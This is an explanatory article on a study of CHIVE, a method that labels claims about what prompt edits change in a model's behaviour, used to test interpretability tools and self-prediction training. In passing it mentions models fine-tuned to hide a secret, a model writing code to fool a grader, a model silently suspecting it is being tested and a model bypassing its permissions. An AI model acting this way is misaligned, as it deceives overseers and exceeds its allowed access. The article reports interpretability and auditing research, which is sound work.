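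### From an odd answer to its cause

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that computes

$$\lfloor u\times\text{max}\rfloor+\text{min}$$

where $u$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma usually claimed that it lay between 2 and 9. CHIVE handles such a case in four steps.

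1. Sample. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rest include system prompts or the use of tools.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the responses to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour is, from 1 to 5. If the behaviour scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the responses, Opus writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it in a single response.
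3. Investigate. An agent makes 5 to 15 separate edits to the prompt and runs the target model repeatedly on each version. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every new response, which gives the rate of the behaviour after each edit.
4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues keep investigations that score at least 8 for tests and at least 7 for training.

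The table shows some of the agent's experiments on Gemma's mistake.

| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
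| Ask the model to find bugs in the function | 43% |

The calculation is the same in every row, but Gemma mostly gets it wrong when the names suggest an upper and a lower limit. The rest of the script has almost no influence, so deleting random lines from it would have revealed nothing about the cause.

### Why the written explanation doesn't count as truth

The agent also writes an explanation, in this case that the names "max" and "min" together override Gemma's arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat these explanations as true, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

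This one has a weakness too. The agent considered whether Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to stay helpful, and rejected the idea because 43% of responses still contained the mistake when the prompt asked it to find bugs. But that request had halved the error rate, so the wording of the task evidently matters as well. The agent's interpretation is debatable, but anyone with access to Gemma can measure the two rates again.

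The test therefore uses only the measured rates. From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues take up to four claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. If $p$ is the rate before the edit and $p'$ the rate after it, the label depends on

$$\Delta=\lvert p'-p\rvert$$

A claim is labeled true if $\Delta$ is at least 0.50 and false if it is at most 0.15. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the mistake from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, so $\Delta$ is 0.83 and the claim is labeled true. Asking for bugs gives a $\Delta$ of 0.44, which is between the two thresholds, so it produces no claim. Leaving a gap between the thresholds makes fewer labels wrong by chance. With 30 responses per version, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. Training labels are noisier because they use only 10 responses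 per version, which raises the standard error to about 22 points.

The false claims are plausible, since each describes an edit that the agent thought worth trying. Further filters remove claims with a vague mechanism, edits that change several things at once, and results that another agent could not reproduce. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering. The filters favour behaviour with one clear cause in the prompt, but the main results were similar without them.

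Each investigation cost about $1.90 for the test data and $0.90 for the training data. A cheaper agent may find less interesting behaviour, but the labels are no less accurate, because they come from running the target model.

### Do tools that read the model's representations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that translate a target model's internal representations into words. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim about it, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Opus could make up to five calls to one of these tools:

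- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's representations. Opus chooses a passage and asks a question about it.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of a single representation. Opus can select up to 32 positions in the text per call.
- A sparse autoencoder supplies descriptions of the 15 most active features at each position that Opus selects.

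All three had helped in earlier auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditing agent tries to find it. In the new test, Opus could read the representations but was not allowed to change them or edit the prompt, because doing either would amount to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

The table shows the results for Gemma, with two other models also taking the place of Opus. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

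| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two tools clearly misled Gemini. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target model, or when more or fewer calls were allowed. Karvonen and colleagues had another Claude model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

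Opus did take the tools into account. In an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. From the conversation alone, Opus estimated a 50% chance that Gemma would stop recommending such models if the prompt were edited to require replies in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and cannot write text, so Opus lowered its estimate to 25%. The lower estimate was more accurate, since the edit had no effect.

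In another case from those runs, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Reading only the conversation, Opus gave a 56% chance that changing this default would change Gemma's choice. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked one from memory and lowered its estimate to 32%. Changing the default stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc".

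Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict no effect. With the autoencoder's descriptions, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

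This may explain why the same tools do well in auditing games. When researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word can appear in the model's representations even though nobody has mentioned it in the conversation, and an auditor can look for such anomalies. In CHIVE's cases, Opus can already read the cause in the prompt, but it lacks evidence that this part of the prompt, rather than another, produced the behaviour.

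### What the result means for the tools in practice

Anthropic, where most of the authors work, uses such tools for the system cards it publishes with its models. In a summary of *Would this change your answer?* on the company's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy for this work. Anyone who can run the target model can check a CHIVE claim without a tool, but system cards often address questions that can't be settled by running the model, such as whether it suspected it was being tested without saying so. CHIVE also mostly finds coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, while a system card may examine a model that writes code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations.

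System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour, but the two are hard to separate. The claim that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass its permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from these tools are only "suggestive evidence" until someone confirms them by intervening. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with a reader who sees only the transcript, which was very informative here.

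Karvonen and colleagues tested another defence of the tools, that they suggest causes nobody had considered. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause, described only the behaviour to two Claude models released before those cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but they don't support the idea that the tool found causes that were hard to guess.

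The test doesn't show whether other tools would do better. All three tested tools read representations, and a method that traces the computation between them might show the missing causal link. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict without running the edit, so it is unclear how much better any tool could have done.

### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained target models to answer "yes" or "no" when shown one of their own conversations followed by a claim. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, so some of that model's improvement could have come from Opus's choice of experiments. Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, which rules out that explanation for its improvement.

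They then tested both models on cues, which they had not targeted in training. The cues were a user's opinion about a Reddit post and suggested answers to exam questions. In every test case the model had given the answer the cue favoured, and it had to predict whether removing the cue would change that answer. Each cell in the table gives the share of "yes" predictions when the cue had mattered, followed by the share when it hadn't. A perfect model would score 100% / 0%.

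| Target model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, from the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model nearly always predicted a change and the large one almost never did. Training made both better at telling cases with a change from cases without one. The training generalised more broadly than in earlier studies, where models trained on some cues learned to report others. But their answers are still unreliable. The large model missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict, although its probabilities ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest. The small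 model wrongly blamed the suggested exam answer about half the time.

The trained models also improved on new CHIVE claims, including claims from staged conversations in which another AI system put them in risky situations. Their AUROC was always within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. When Karvonen and colleagues removed the filters, both models slightly outperformed Opus, mainly on behaviour with a vague mechanism. Training may help most there because a reader has little to reason from, while the model was trained on thousands of examples of how it tends to behave.

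### Training a model to write the explanation itself

A yes-or-no prediction requires someone to propose the edit first. An open explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought of, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models on the agents' written reports. Each report lists causes, the experiments that support them, and the hypotheses that failed.

On cues, this worked for only one of the two models. Each model was asked why it had given its answer, to test whether it cited the cue when the cue had mattered and only then. The large model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Opus. Nearly all of the gain came from the Reddit posts, where accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.65. On exam questions it rose only from about 0.68 to 0.71. The small model learned to cite cues whether or not they had mattered. It cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion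 had mattered and 82% of cases where it hadn't.

On new CHIVE cases, these explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, perhaps partly because of the training format. The agents' reports cite measured results from experiments, so a model that imitates them invents specific results for experiments that nobody has run. A roughly correct explanation may still help a weak simulator, but a strong one already predicts well from the conversation, so a confident error can reduce its accuracy more.

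Self-explanations helped every simulator in the earlier study by Mayne and colleagues, which used decisions about cases with a few listed features. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference in tasks may explain the different results. They also found that training made the models more likely to mention the right trigger when a case had only one. But they consider this weak evidence, because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test.

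### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider can learn?

A trained model that only matches Opus may have no information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. To test for this privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on claims about Llama. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed.

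Earlier findings were more positive. In results from February 2026, Li and colleagues trained the same two models to explain how a hint affected Qwen's answers. Qwen was exactly right in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. But Qwen had also explained Llama better than Llama did, so part of its advantage may be general skill. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues had models predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second character. Llama 3 70B did this 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour. But the researchers found no such success with long outputs such as stories, and Karvonen and colleagues report finding none with hints either.

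Guo and colleagues found a different kind of advantage. Their models' explanations tracked changes in behaviour that the training labels did not describe, and did so better than explanations from a fresh copy.

The table compares what the explainers had to work with.

| Study | What the explainer sees | What it predicts | Advantage for the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A prompt | A property of the target's answer | Yes, for short answers |
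| Li and colleagues | A question with a hint | Whether removing the hint changes the answer, and to what | Yes for Qwen, no for Llama |
| Guo and colleagues | A question or request with a cue | Whether removing the cue changes the response, and to what | Yes, over a fresh copy |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The conversation, the target's response and the usual rate of the behaviour | Whether an edit changes that rate by at least 30 points | No |

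In the CHIVE test, the outsider is given the target's response and its usual rate, whereas in the experiments with hints it also has to predict the response. This difference could matter a great deal, because it makes the target's access to its own normal answer less of an advantage in the CHIVE test. Karvonen and colleagues offer two other explanations. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that depends on the models and the task, or it may need more training data when the behaviour is so varied, because both models must learn how the target generally behaves before private information can make a difference.

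The CHIVE test could also miss the effect that Guo and colleagues found. Its labels describe the target model's behaviour before training, so a model that correctly described its changed behaviour would lose points wherever it differed from the original behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its behaviour almost unchanged, and its predictions were no better. A change in behaviour is therefore unlikely to explain the missing advantage, but this experiment doesn't test whether a model's predictions would follow such a change.

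Several experiments could help decide between these explanations. Repeating the CHIVE comparison with the target's response and usual rate hidden would show whether revealing them had erased the target's advantage. Adding training data until the outsider stops improving would show whether an advantage appears later. A more direct test would train the target further on something else to change its behaviour, then measure the effects of the edits again without giving either model any new labels. If the target's predictions followed the change and the outsider's didn't, the target would have to be using information about itself that the shared training data lacked. Researchers would need to repeat this test with several pairs of models, in both directions.
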